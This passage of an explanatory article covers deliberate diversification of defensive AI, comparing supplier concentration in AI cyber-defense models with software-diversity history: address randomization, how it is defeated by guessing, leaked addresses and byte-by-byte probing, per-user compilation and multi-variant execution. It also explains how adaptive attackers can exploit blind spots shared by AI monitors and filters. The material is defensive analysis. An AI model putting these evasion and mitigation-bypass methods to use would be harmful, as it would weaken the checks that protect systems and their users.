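# Deliberate diversification of defensive AI: randomization, ensembles and per-deployment variation

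## What is deliberate diversification, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Deliberate diversification of defensive AI means making the AI systems that protect computers differ from one another, so that an attack that gets past one has a fair chance of failing against the next. Defensive AI here means AI models that find and fix software flaws, detect intrusions or malware, or filter harmful input. The idea comes from software security, where engineers have for about two decades shipped programs whose internal layout varies from machine to machine. Whether it carries over to AI models is an open question, which matters in practice because many organisations now get their defensive AI from the same few suppliers.

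### Defensive AI and its suppliers

The use that drew most attention in 2026 was finding flaws in source code. In April the AI company Anthropic gave a group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at this work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By late May Anthropic and about 50 partners had used it to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's own count in *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides independent evidence by comparing firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The two groups differ in more than access to one model, so the exact size of the effect is somewhat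 uncertain.

AI models also monitor running systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists intrusion detection, security alert sorting and malware classification among their tasks. Such a system learns a statistical model of normal activity and flags departures from it. A third use is filtering, in which one model checks another AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful.

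Much of this work now relies on a few models. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI's comparable programme, Daybreak, served 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, and more than 35 partner products and services include OpenAI's cyber models (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The partners include Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos, Fortinet and Cloudflare (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A customer who buys from two of these vendors for variety may therefore get the same model twice. The vendors also cannot be cleanly divided by laboratory, since Anthropic names Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners of Glasswing.

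Public bodies use the same suppliers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry all have access to OpenAI's cyber models or tools. In November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, another model for finding and patching flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

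Programme lists show who has access, but give little indication of how much anyone relies on it. The best survey figures on concentration come from finance and cover AI of every kind, so they bear on security only indirectly. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The shares total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier. In an older survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three outside suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named. The Bank has since taken up concentration as a risk in its own right, and its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* mentions work on concentration among third-party model providers.

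Mosk also found that as the firms with Mythos discovered more flaws themselves, outside researchers paid through bug bounties reported about half as many in those firms' code and moved their effort to other companies. Perhaps there was less left for them to find. But it also means that fewer people with other methods were examining that code, so its security depended more on what that one model can detect.

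### The monoculture argument

In computing, a monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one fault or attack affects most of them. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists for a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is the classic statement of the problem. It criticized Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on nearly all desktop computers. A flaw in Windows was therefore a flaw in nearly all of them, and a worm could use it to spread from one machine to the next.

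One critic, Gartenberg, replied in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that any popular operating system will attract virus writers, and that Macintosh users had suffered plenty of viruses when Apple's market share was larger. This is probably right about how often attackers try, but diversity still limits how many machines each attack can reach. If two unrelated systems split the market evenly, criminals may well attack both, but each attack can reach only half the machines, and they have to do the work twice.

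Within three years, Microsoft itself moved towards variety, announcing in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms. The best-known technique of this kind is address randomization (ASLR), which loads a program's parts at unpredictable memory addresses. A company can therefore dominate a market and still ship copies that differ in the details an attacker relies on, though the 2003 debate tended to treat market share and sameness as one issue. An AI company could in principle vary its models in the same way.

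A security product can itself cause many computers to fail at once. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, whose "sensor" program watches a computer for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows sensors a file of new detection settings. A bug in its checking tool had let faulty data through, and when the sensors loaded the file, they read memory out of bounds and Windows crashed. The company reverted the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The effects were still widespread because many enterprises with critical services used the product.

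No attacker was involved. TechCentral.ie quoted CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying, "This was not a cyberattack." Mac and Linux machines kept running, so an organisation with a mixed fleet still had some working computers. Running different sensor versions did not help. Customers could keep part of their fleet one or two releases behind, but that setting controlled only the sensor software. The faulty settings file went to every online Windows machine with version 7.11 or later, a version that had been out since February, and the older and newer releases were identical in the part that failed. CrowdStrike promised, among other remedies, to send such updates to a small group of machines first, which keeps the rest of the fleet different for long enough to notice a crash.

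Everyone noticed the crashed computers, but an AI defender that misses an attack would fail more quietly. When several defenders share a blind spot, meaning they all miss the same set of cases, none of them raises an alarm, and to the people in charge this looks like agreement that nothing is wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes this point about AI agents that check one another's work.

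### What sameness is worth to an attacker

A monoculture helps an attacker in two ways. An attack that works on one system works on all the others, so the effort of finding it is spread over thousands of victims. The attacker can also obtain a copy of the defender's system, try attacks on it in private until one succeeds, and touch the real target only once. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) trace mass exploitation to the predictability of identical systems. Most software attacks rely on knowing how the target will behave, so if each installation differs from the attacker's copy, an attack that succeeds on the copy is less certain to work on the victim.

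A defensive measure can make attacks harder to reuse across sites without making them harder to rehearse, or the reverse. If two publicly sold malware detectors split a market evenly, each attack reaches half as many sites, but an attacker can still buy both products and rehearse against them. Restricting access to a model makes rehearsal harder but leaves the sites as alike as before. OpenAI's security partners, for example, do not give customers the underlying models, though an outsider may still be able to test against a partner's product. An attack that does get through can then be reused on all the sites. Rehearsal also matters to an attacker who has only one target and therefore no interest in reuse.

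### Three arrangements

A variant is one of several versions that do the same job but differ in build, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or configuration. Defenders can spread variants across sites, run several side by side, or swap them over time.

When different sites run different variants, the closest counterpart to an individually compiled program is local fine-tuning, in which a company takes a general trained model, called a base model, and trains a copy further on its own network traffic or code. Sites can also buy from different suppliers, or each choose a configuration at random during installation. The strength of a random choice depends on its entropy, which measures the attacker's uncertainty about the choice in bits. A choice among 2^*n* equally likely options has *n* bits of entropy, so a choice among eight such configurations has only three bits.

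An ensemble is a set of model variants that one site runs on the same input, plus a rule for combining their answers. It is heterogeneous if the models have different origins. Similar systems are already in use. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported in May 2026 that Palo Alto Networks had found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month, and that a new Microsoft system runs on several models at once. The 75 is a combined total for both companies' models, so it is impossible to tell from it how many bugs the second company's models added. About 30% of the findings across Palo Alto's products were false, but that rate fell after the company trained the model on the environment it was searching.

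The combining rule trades off the miss rate, which is the share of real threats that a defender lets through, against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Flagging a case when any one model flags it can only lower the miss rate and raise the false-alarm rate. Requiring every model to flag it has the reverse effect.

Security engineers use the term "moving-target defense" for a site that changes its variant over time so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. (Larsen and his co-authors use the term more broadly, for variation in time, space or both.) An AI defender might draw a new configuration each week, or randomly choose which of several models judges each request.

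| Arrangement | Forms with AI defenders | What the attacker loses | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sites, different variants | Locally fine-tuned copies; a random configuration for each site; different suppliers | Reuse across sites, and rehearsal if outsiders cannot get the site's copy | Each site still rests on a single variant |
| One site, several variants on the same input | Ensembles | The ability to win by fooling one model | Reuse and rehearsal, if every site runs the same ensemble |
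| One site, changing variants | Models or configurations redrawn at intervals or for each request | The lasting value of what he has learned about the site | Any attack that works on the whole rotation |

Organisations can combine these methods, and might want to when they use a popular ensemble. If ten thousand companies install the same three-model product, each may be safer than it was with one model, but together they are still a monoculture.

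### Different in appearance, different in failure

All three arrangements depend on transfer, the success of an attack made against one model when the attacker uses it on another. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much. Let *k* variants share the sites equally, and let *t* be the chance that an attack built against one of them also works on any given other. The attack then reaches, on average, this share of all sites:

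1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × *t*

With four variants and no transfer, an attack reaches 25% of deployments. With a transfer rate of *t* = 0.6, it reaches 70%, and increasing the number of variants to twenty only lowers this to 62%. The reach never falls below *t*, however many variants there are.

For an ensemble, the corresponding quantity is failure correlation, which measures how much more often two defenders fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same attack 1% of the time, so adding the second detector would cut misses by 90%. If both miss the same attack 5% of the time, they fail together five times as often as independence predicts, and the second detector only halves the misses. Ghanem defines a ratio of this kind for a model that writes code and a model that checks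 it. A value of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher value means they are correlated. The value can also be below 1 if one system is strong where the other is weak.

AI models that look unrelated may still fail together because of what they share. Ghanem uses the term "shared generative substrate" for what two models may have in common: training data, base weights, training procedure, and the tools and prompts around the model. A model from a second supplier has a different training procedure and usually different weights, but much of its training data is typically the same public code and text. Fine-tuned copies of one base model have even more in common. Two companies with separate owners, managers and engineers can count as independent under the usual standards for verification even if they license the same model and therefore miss the same flaws. Conventional program-analysis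 tools and mathematical proofs differ more deeply from these models, for the classes of flaw they cover, because their judgements are not learned from examples. Ghanem presents the central claim, that models of common origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly across all three roles.

The number of suppliers, versions or random settings is therefore weak evidence that diversification works. Evaluators need to test whether variants that look different also fail in different cases. They need to test this against both ordinary threats and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs attacks to exploit the cases that all the variants miss.

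## How does address randomization protect programs, and what defeats it?

ASLR makes memory addresses unpredictable to protect programs against memory-corruption attacks, in which an attacker uses a programming error to overwrite part of a running program's memory. An attacker can still succeed by learning the addresses, or by guessing them if there are few enough possibilities.

### Why an attack needs addresses

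The best-known memory-corruption error is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for input and copies the input in without checking its length. If the input is too long, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, often including a return address, which determines where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who replaces this address controls what the processor does next.

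The new number has to be the address of something useful to the attacker. In early attacks, this was code that the attacker had included in the input. Operating systems stopped most of these attacks by marking memory that holds data as non-executable, so that the processor will not run anything stored there. *SoK* (Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, 2014), a survey of automated software diversity, describes how attackers then turned to code already in the program. They chain together short fragments of this code or use whole functions. For example, every Unix program loads a standard library that includes a function for running other programs.

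Without randomization, these addresses are the same on every machine that runs the same version of the software. The Slammer worm of 2003 used the same code to infect 75,000 database servers, according to Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*.

With address space layout randomization (ASLR), the operating system adds a random offset to the starting address of each memory area when a program starts. Suppose a useful function lies 300,000 bytes after the start of its library. Attackers can learn that distance from their own copy of the software, because ASLR does not change it, but they cannot learn from that copy where the library starts on the victim's machine. If they guess wrong, the processor jumps to the wrong address and the program will probably crash. The programming error is still there, but it is much harder to exploit.

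### From a compiler experiment to a default setting

The idea goes back to *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997), which pointed out that copies of a program are far more alike than they need to be. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves open details such as how much space separates two items in memory. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, usually settled these details the same way every time. The paper proposed settling them at random. A correct program would behave as before, but an attack that relied on the usual arrangement would fail.

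To test this, they modified gcc, a common compiler. Whenever a program reserved more than 16 bytes on the stack (the memory area that holds return addresses and temporary data), the compiler added 8 to 64 bytes of padding, in steps of 8. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program. The extra processor time was negligible in tests on two programs, though the method seemed to need 10–15% more stack space. The protection was weak because eight possible amounts of padding give only three bits of entropy per item. The padding also left a second copy of the attacker's input at a predictable address.

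ASLR in its present form comes from PaX, a set of security patches for Linux. PaX randomizes the memory layout when a program starts rather than at compile time, so vendors can ship identical copies and each machine still gets its own layout. It independently shifts the program's own code, the area that holds shared libraries, and the stack, with 16, 16 and 24 bits of entropy respectively on 32-bit PCs. The developers, writing as PaXTeam (2015), said in *Increasing the range of address-space layout randomization* that the design had not changed since 2001.

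By 2013 nearly all modern operating systems had ASLR, including Windows, Linux, iOS and Android, according to *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013). It remains standard in 2026. Most modern Linux distributions turn it on by default, and it is among the most widely deployed protections of its kind, according to *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*, a documentation page for Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution.

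### How long guessing takes

With 16 bits of entropy, a library can start at any of 2^16 = 65,536 positions. The number of guesses an attacker needs to find it depends on whether the layout changes between guesses.

If the layout stays the same between tries, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess. The right position is equally likely to come up at any point in the search, so finding it among 65,536 possibilities takes (65,536 + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 32,768. If the layout changes after every try, earlier guesses don't help. Each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, so the average is 65,536 tries. Even re-randomizing after every try therefore only doubles the average number of tries, which is the same as adding one bit of entropy.

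PaX's documentation gives the chance of success within *x* tries, for *n* bits:

- fixed layout: *x* / 2^*n*
- layout that changes after every try: 1 − (1 − 2^−*n*)^*x*

With 16 bits of randomness, an attacker who makes 16,384 tries has a 25% chance of success against a fixed layout and a 22% chance against one that changes after every try. After 65,536 tries, the attacker is certain to succeed against the fixed layout and has a 63% chance against the changing one.

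Fixed layouts are common on servers. A web server often handles connections in child processes that inherit the parent's memory layout. When a child crashes, the parent replaces it with another that has the same layout, so the attacker can continue the attack.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how well 16 bits of randomization protect a real server, Apache running on Linux with PaX and non-executable data. Apache had no known buffer overflow at the time, so they added one that resembled a real flaw in an Oracle add-on. A conventional attack would have had to guess the positions of both the stack and the library, and guessing both together means guessing 40 bits. The team found an attack that needed only the library's position.

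In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. The number of child processes Apache could run at once limited the attack's speed, and the team left that number at the default of 150. A lower limit would have slowed the attack, but even if it had been a hundred times slower, it would have taken only six hours on average.

Shacham and his co-authors concluded that on 32-bit systems, ASLR of this kind did little more than slow worms down slightly. There was also little room for improvement. They calculated that such systems could randomize at most 20 bits when a program starts, which would take only 16 times as long to guess as 16 bits. They thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit computers, where they expected that at least 40 bits could be randomized.

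The table shows how quickly the work grows. The last column simply scales up the 216-second average, so it is only a rough guide.

| Entropy | Average tries, fixed layout | Average tries, layout changes each time | Average time at the speed of the 2004 test, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | about 1 million | 58 minutes |
| 28 bits | 134 million | 268 million | 10 days |
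| 40 bits | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

In practice, some 64-bit systems had fewer than 40 bits of randomness. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) put 64-bit Linux at 28 bits and 64-bit Mac OS X at only 16, no more than the 32-bit Linux system that Shacham's team had attacked. An attacker might be willing to spend ten days guessing 28 bits, but the attempt would cause 134 million crashes, which the server's owner would probably notice.

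### What a leaked address gives away

An attacker who can find out the layout does not need to guess addresses. The PaX documentation acknowledges that attacks that need addresses have only a small chance of success if the attacker has to guess them, but are 100% reliable if another bug lets the attacker read them.

An attacker who learns one address can defeat ASLR for a whole library, because ASLR shifts everything in the library by the same offset. In the earlier example, the useful function lay 300,000 bytes into its library. If an attacker learns that this function is at address 5,300,000, the library must start at 5,000,000, and the attacker can work out the address of everything else in it. The entropy of the library's position drops to zero, whether it began as 16 bits or 40.

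Researchers responded with finer-grained randomization, which shuffles the functions, or even the individual instructions, inside a library. A single leaked address then reveals only the code immediately around it. However, Snow and his co-authors showed that this fails if the attacker can use the same leak repeatedly. Their attack read one block of memory, followed the references in it to other blocks of code, and repeated this until it had enough usable fragments. It then assembled the rest of the attack at runtime to fit that layout.

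The whole attack took 22.5 seconds against Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7. Against Internet Explorer 10 on Windows 8, it took 15.4 or 2.3 seconds, depending on the type of leak, but the researchers had planted those leaks themselves in a browser plug-in. They also wanted to attack applications with finely randomized code, but the applications did not run after the randomizing tool altered them. Instead, the researchers searched 52 library files that the tool had randomized and found slightly more usable code fragments than in the originals.

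Bittau and his co-authors showed that some servers leak their layout even without a bug that exposes memory. The attacker needs only a buffer overflow and a server that restarts its processes after a crash. Each try either crashes the process or does not, which gives the attacker one bit of information. An overflow can overwrite a single byte of a secret value and leave the rest intact, so the attacker can test one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values and takes 128 tries to find on average. Guessing eight unknown bytes together would take up to 2^64 tries, but guessing them one after another takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048.

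For 64-bit Linux with 28 bits of entropy, this reduced the average number of tries needed to find the layout from 134 million to 640. The complete attack took fewer than 4,000 requests and about 20 minutes. It worked on the nginx web server, the MySQL database, and a small server that a colleague had written and whose code the team had never seen. The attackers did not need a copy of the software beforehand, because the attack retrieved one from the server's memory. Keeping a program secret, or altering it for each site, may therefore offer less protection than it seems.

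The attack works only if the replacement process has the same layout as the one that crashed, and the team had not adapted it to Windows. A server that draws a new layout after each crash defeats it, because the bytes the attacker has already worked out are no longer correct. Re-randomization raises the work of guessing byte by byte from 640 tries back to hundreds of millions, but it only doubles the work of guessing a whole address at a time.

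### What stronger randomization costs

Ordinary ASLR randomizes addresses once, when a program starts. Finer-grained methods use extra memory for as long as programs run. Normally, many running programs share one copy of a library, but they can share a block of memory only if its contents are identical for all of them. Traditional fine-grained randomization makes this sharing impossible because it arranges the code differently for each program (Backes, 2014).

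Changing the layout while a program is running could also defeat the attack Snow's team designed, if the change happens before the attacker has gathered enough code. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, measured how long that takes in applications such as the nginx server and the Firefox browser. They found that the layout has to change at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the application. They also found that every leaked code address they started from led to the same code, though some led there faster than others.

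Changes that frequent slow programs down. Snow and his co-authors cite a system by Giuffrida and colleagues that re-randomizes parts of an operating system. Doing so every second added nearly 50% to running time, and doing so every five seconds added over 10%. Ahmed's team recommends an interval between those two, so the overhead might also fall between them, although the figures come from different kinds of software and newer systems may be faster.

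Ahmed and her or his co-authors' results were kinder to fine-grained randomization than Snow's.

A single round of shuffling individual instructions removed up to 90% of the usable fragments, and attackers using the search methods then known could not build arbitrary attacks from the rest. The team tested different tools from the one Snow's group used, which may explain the disagreement.

### When address randomization works

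Past experience suggests that address randomization works under four conditions: the program behaves as it did before, the random choice stays secret, the entropy is high, and an attacker's wrong guesses cause crashes that the defender can see.

Address randomization usually leaves a program's behaviour unchanged because a correct program does not depend on the particular addresses at which it runs. However, PaX's developers warned that shifting memory areas changes the gaps between them, so a program that needs one very large block of memory may fail to get it. Shacham's team added that randomized programs are harder to debug. An AI model has no comparable specification of which details can vary, so randomizing the model may change its answers.

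The method can be public as long as the random choice stays secret. PaX published its full design, including the number of bits randomized in each area of memory. Forrest and her co-authors compared the random details to automatically generated secrets that a normal program never needs but an attacker must have. A secret that changes each time a program starts is safer than one built into a file. Shacham's team pointed out that if the random choice happens during compilation, any user of the same machine can look up the layout of the shared libraries.

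Every part of a program that an attacker could use needs high entropy. Shacham's attack targeted the library because its address, with 16 bits of entropy, was easier to guess than the stack's, with 24. Some parts had no entropy at all. In 2014, Bittau's team noted that Linux usually loaded a program's main code at a fixed address even when it randomized the libraries, and that some Windows libraries did not support ASLR. Ubuntu's documentation now lists the main program among the parts that Linux randomizes. Implementation mistakes can also reduce entropy. Marco Gisbert (2016), in *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's Weaknesses on 32 and 64 Bit Systems*, lists a mistake on certain AMD processors that removed 87.5% of the entropy, or three bits if the figure refers to the number of possible positions. He also describes a way to bypass full ASLR on 64-bit Linux in less than a second.

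An attacker has to guess on the real target, where each wrong guess can cause a crash that alerts the defender. PaX's developers therefore recommended combining ASLR with a system that detects crashes and responds to them. Shacham's team doubted that this would help. An administrator could not react within 216 seconds, and if the system shut the server down automatically, attackers could take a website offline just by causing crashes. If ten crashes in a minute set off the alarm, an attacker could also avoid it by making nine guesses a minute indefinitely.

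That objection is strong with 16 bits of randomness but much weaker with 28. An attacker making nine guesses a minute against a fixed layout would need two and a half days on average to guess 16 bits, and about 28 years to guess 28.

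## What happens when every installation gets its own build?

Address randomization moves a program's code around in memory, but the code itself stays the same on every machine. A compiler can go further and give each customer a different program file. An attack prepared on one copy then usually fails on the others, and the programs run only slightly slower. The bigger drawback is that the vendor later has to test, sign, patch and debug thousands of different files.

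### From "program evolution" to an app store

In 1993 the computer scientist Fred Cohen described what he called the ultimate attack, in which someone with full access to a computer studies a program's built-in defenses, then alters the program so that it still passes its own checks. Cohen proposed making this attack take too much effort to be worthwhile, even if it could eventually succeed. A defender would "evolve" a program into many equivalent versions, for example by adding useless computation. Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, report that Cohen thought it most secure to do this "at the factory", though it took more effort than giving everyone the same copy.

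That effort was impractical while vendors sold software on mass-produced CDs. In *E unibus pluram* (2010), Franz argued that downloads and rented cloud servers had made it affordable. He proposed an app store with a built-in "multicompiler", which would generate a new version of a program for each person who downloaded it. All versions would do the same job, and neither users nor programmers would have to do anything differently.

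Franz estimated the price of a separate build using the Firefox browser, which took about 30 minutes to compile on a server. At early 2010 rental prices, that came to 9 cents a copy. Much of a compiler's work is the same for every copy, so Homescu and his co-authors later cut the cost by doing that part once and storing the result. At April 2013 prices, a million different copies of Firefox cost between $7,020 and $13,520, depending on the type of server, or roughly one cent each. Firefox 4 had over 7 million downloads in its first 24 hours. At the lowest of those rates, a separate build for each download would have cost about $49,000.

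### How a compiler varies a program

An ordinary compiler tries to pick the fastest way to carry out each step of a program. Often several ways are equally good, and a diversifying compiler chooses among them at random. Larsen and colleagues list many such choices. For example, the compiler can put functions in any order in the file, or vary which registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots) hold which values. A code fragment that loads a number into one register in the attacker's copy may then use another register in the victim's.

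The simplest change is to insert no-ops, instructions that do nothing. They can break up the code fragments that attackers chain together, as this example from Homescu's team shows. Instructions on common PC processors vary in length, so a processor that starts reading in the middle of one may read an unintended instruction. The attacker needs the unintended code to end in a "return", which passes control to the next fragment in the chain.

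| | Bytes in the file | Read from the first byte | Read from the second byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 89 11 01 c3 | Store a value; add two registers | Add a register to a value in memory; return |
| After | 89 11 **90** 01 c3 | Store a value; do nothing; add two registers | A different instruction, which absorbs the return |

The program still does what its programmer intended, but the attacker's fragment is gone. The extra byte also shifts all the code after it. These shifts add up, and Homescu's team calculated that beyond the first few kilobytes each fragment has at least several hundred plausible positions. An attacker who needs ten fragments has to find all ten. The team treated the shifts as independent, which is optimistic for nearby fragments because they move by nearly the same amount.

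Inserting more no-ops does not always increase diversity. If the compiler puts one before every instruction, their positions become predictable again. In tests on one large program, inserting a no-op before about 26% of instructions worked best. High entropy can also be misleading. If all the inserted no-ops lie directly in front of a fragment, an attacker who jumps to its old address runs through them and still reaches the fragment. The researchers therefore also counted how many fragments "survived", meaning they still did the same thing at the same address.

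### Fewer no-ops where they cost time

A no-op slows a program down each time the processor executes it. Most programs spend nearly all their time in a small part of their code, so the no-ops in that part account for most of the slowdown. Homescu, Neisius and colleagues (2013), in *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity*, ran each program on sample data first, counted how often each part ran, and inserted fewer no-ops in the busiest parts. For code that ran *x* times, the chance of inserting a no-op before an instruction was

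*p*(*x*) = *p*max − (*p*max − *p*min) × log(1 + *x*) / log(1 + *x*max)

where *x*max is the count for the busiest code. Code that never ran in the trial got no-ops at the highest rate, *p*max, and the busiest code at the lowest, *p*min.

They tested this on a standard set of benchmark programs. The table gives the average slowdown across the set and the number of surviving fragments in two of the programs.

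| Chance of a no-op before each instruction | Average slowdown | Survivors among 566,342 fragments (largest program) | Survivors among 1,362 fragments (a small program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% everywhere | 8% | 247 | 17 |
| 30% everywhere | 5% | 271 | 46 |
| 10–50%, depending on use | 3% | 254 | 22 |
| 0–30%, depending on use | 1% | 274 | 59 |

Profiling cut the overhead from 8% to 1% and made little difference to security in the largest program. In one small program, more than three times as many fragments survived at the setting with the lowest overhead, though still only 4% of the original number. Another small program kept 18% of its 344 fragments. Small programs benefit less in relative terms, but they also contain less code for an attacker to use.

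An attacker might also look for fragments that many versions share. Among 25 versions of the largest program at the lowest-overhead setting, 109,543 fragments appeared in the same place in at least two versions, but only 44 did in twelve or more. Across all ten programs, the number shared by twelve or more versions was between 40 and 67. The later study by Homescu and colleagues suggests why this number varied so little. The compiler attached the same start-up and shut-down code to every program, and the diversifying tool never processed it, so this small component stayed the same across otherwise varied versions.

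The researchers also tried to attack 25 versions of PHP, the software that runs many websites. Using two tools that assemble attacks automatically, they found no attack that worked on more than one version, and the surviving code fragments were not enough to build one. This is good evidence that attackers can't reuse an attack from one machine on another with a different build. It is little evidence of protection against attackers who can read the victim's memory or reconstruct its code from crashes, since the attacks by Snow's and Bittau's teams adapt to whatever build is running.

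### Why individual builds are hard to maintain

Larsen and his co-authors cite an estimate that a security technique can be widely adopted only if it slows programs by less than 5–10%. A 1% slowdown is well below that, yet in 2014 they described ASLR as the only randomizing defense in deployment. The main obstacles are probably in maintenance, because the software industry's tools are designed for customers who all have the same file.

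**Testing and signing.** Vendors normally test the file they ship. Franz suggested testing one representative build and trusting the compiler to produce equivalent ones, but he admitted that users might be hard to persuade. Users also can't compare a download's checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, with a published value. Operating systems check digital signatures to confirm where a program came from, so a vendor has to sign each build separately. If software on the customer's machine rewrites the program file after installation, the original signature no longer matches.

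When a program crashes, it can send the vendor the memory address where it failed. The vendor converts this address into a line of source code and counts how many customers have the same problem. With individual builds, the same bug produces a different address for each customer, and storing a conversion table for every build would take too much space. Homescu's team favoured a solution Franz had outlined, in which each build contains the random number, or seed, that the compiler used. The vendor can use the seed to recreate the build and translate its crash reports into a standard form.

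A patch usually contains only the bytes that change, so it fits only one build. Under Franz's scheme, the customer's computer sends the vendor its seed and version number. The vendor recompiles the customer's old build, compiles the new one with the same seed, and sends the difference. The seed must stay secret, because anyone with the seed, the source code and the compiler can reproduce the customer's exact program.

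Franz hoped this would also stop attackers from studying patches. By comparing a program before and after an update, attackers can see which flaw the vendor fixed and then target people who have not updated yet. A patch for one customer's build is little use to an attacker who doesn't have that build. However, an attacker who is also a customer can compare their own copy before and after the update. To hide the fix from that attacker, the vendor would have to send a complete replacement compiled with a new seed, which is a much larger download than a patch.

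**Distribution.** Download services rely on caching, keeping copies of one popular file on servers near the users. Caching doesn't help when each file is built for a single installation. The vendor also has to keep a stock of finished builds so that downloads can start without delay, and any left over when a new version comes out are wasted. Homescu's team estimated that a million Firefox builds would take up 38 terabytes and cost $103 a day to store at 2013 prices. A large vendor can afford that, but it would need a different delivery system.

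Randomizing programs on customers' own machines avoids some of these problems. Everyone downloads the same file, and if the changes happen only in memory as the program loads, the signature remains valid. But the tool has to work from machine code, and Cohen proved that no method can always separate the code in a program file from the data. A wrong guess may crash the program, so some tools leave doubtful parts unchanged, where attackers can still use them. Homescu's team reported that its own method eliminated up to 99.99% of fragments, compared with up to 80% for one of these cautious tools. Malware or the user can also switch the randomization off.

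A vendor that maintained a separately fine-tuned AI model for each customer would face similar difficulties with testing and updates.

### Running variants side by side

Individual builds protect a customer only while the attacker doesn't know which build that customer has. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed a design that does not depend on a secret. One site runs several variants of a program on the same input, and a monitor treats differences in their behavior as a sign of attack. Security researchers call this multi-variant execution.

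Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, give an example with two variants. One uses only memory addresses that start with 0, and the other uses only addresses that start with 1. An attack that supplies a fixed address can work in at most one variant, while the other will crash or behave differently, and the monitor can then stop both. This defense works even if the attacker knows everything about both variants, so guessing and leaked addresses no longer help.

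Running variants side by side at least doubles the processing for each request, though the slowdown can be small on servers that spend most of their time waiting for disks or networks. The variants must also behave identically when there is no attack. Programs that do several things at once may do them in a slightly different order each time, so two healthy variants can diverge and cause a false alarm. This problem would be much worse with AI models. Two correct builds of a program should agree on every harmless input, but two AI models can disagree simply because one is mistaken.

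### Protections that cancel each other out

The research company Galois built a multi-variant system for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Automated Software Diversity*, its engineers warn that if randomization reduces an attack's chance of success to *P*, *N* variants together reduce it to *P*^*N* only if each variant fails independently. With a 10% chance and three independent variants, the combined chance would be 0.1%. But combining two good techniques can make the variants fail together.

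Suppose the function an attacker wants to run is at address 12345 in one variant and ABCDE in the other, and both variants have the same stack layout. A buffer overflow replaces the return address in both with the same value, so the attacker can send only one variant to the right function, and the monitor detects the difference.

Now suppose the defender adds another protection by shuffling the variables on the stack. The return address is no longer the same distance from the overflowing buffer in the two variants, so a single long input can write 12345 over the first variant's return address and ABCDE over the second's. Both variants run the function, and the monitor detects no difference. The attacker has to know or guess both layouts, but the original design was attractive because it didn't rely on such secrets. The same shuffling would still make an attack harder to reuse if the two variants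 were at different companies.

Moving variables to a separate stack can cause a similar problem. Compilers can do this with the variables most at risk of overflow to protect the return addresses. But in a multi-variant system, an attack that tries to reach another function's data often has to overwrite a return address on the way, and the monitor detects the result. If the return addresses are on a different stack, the attacker can reach the data undetected.

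In *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity*, Davis, Larsen and colleagues at Galois (2016) describe several such combinations of techniques that aren't vulnerable individually. They therefore recommend choosing a set of variants deliberately instead of randomizing as much as possible. They suggest two "twins" with the same data layout but different code layouts, plus a third variant with the data in reverse order. The twins expose attacks that need different values in each variant, and the third exposes overflows that run in only one direction.

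### Changing the target over time

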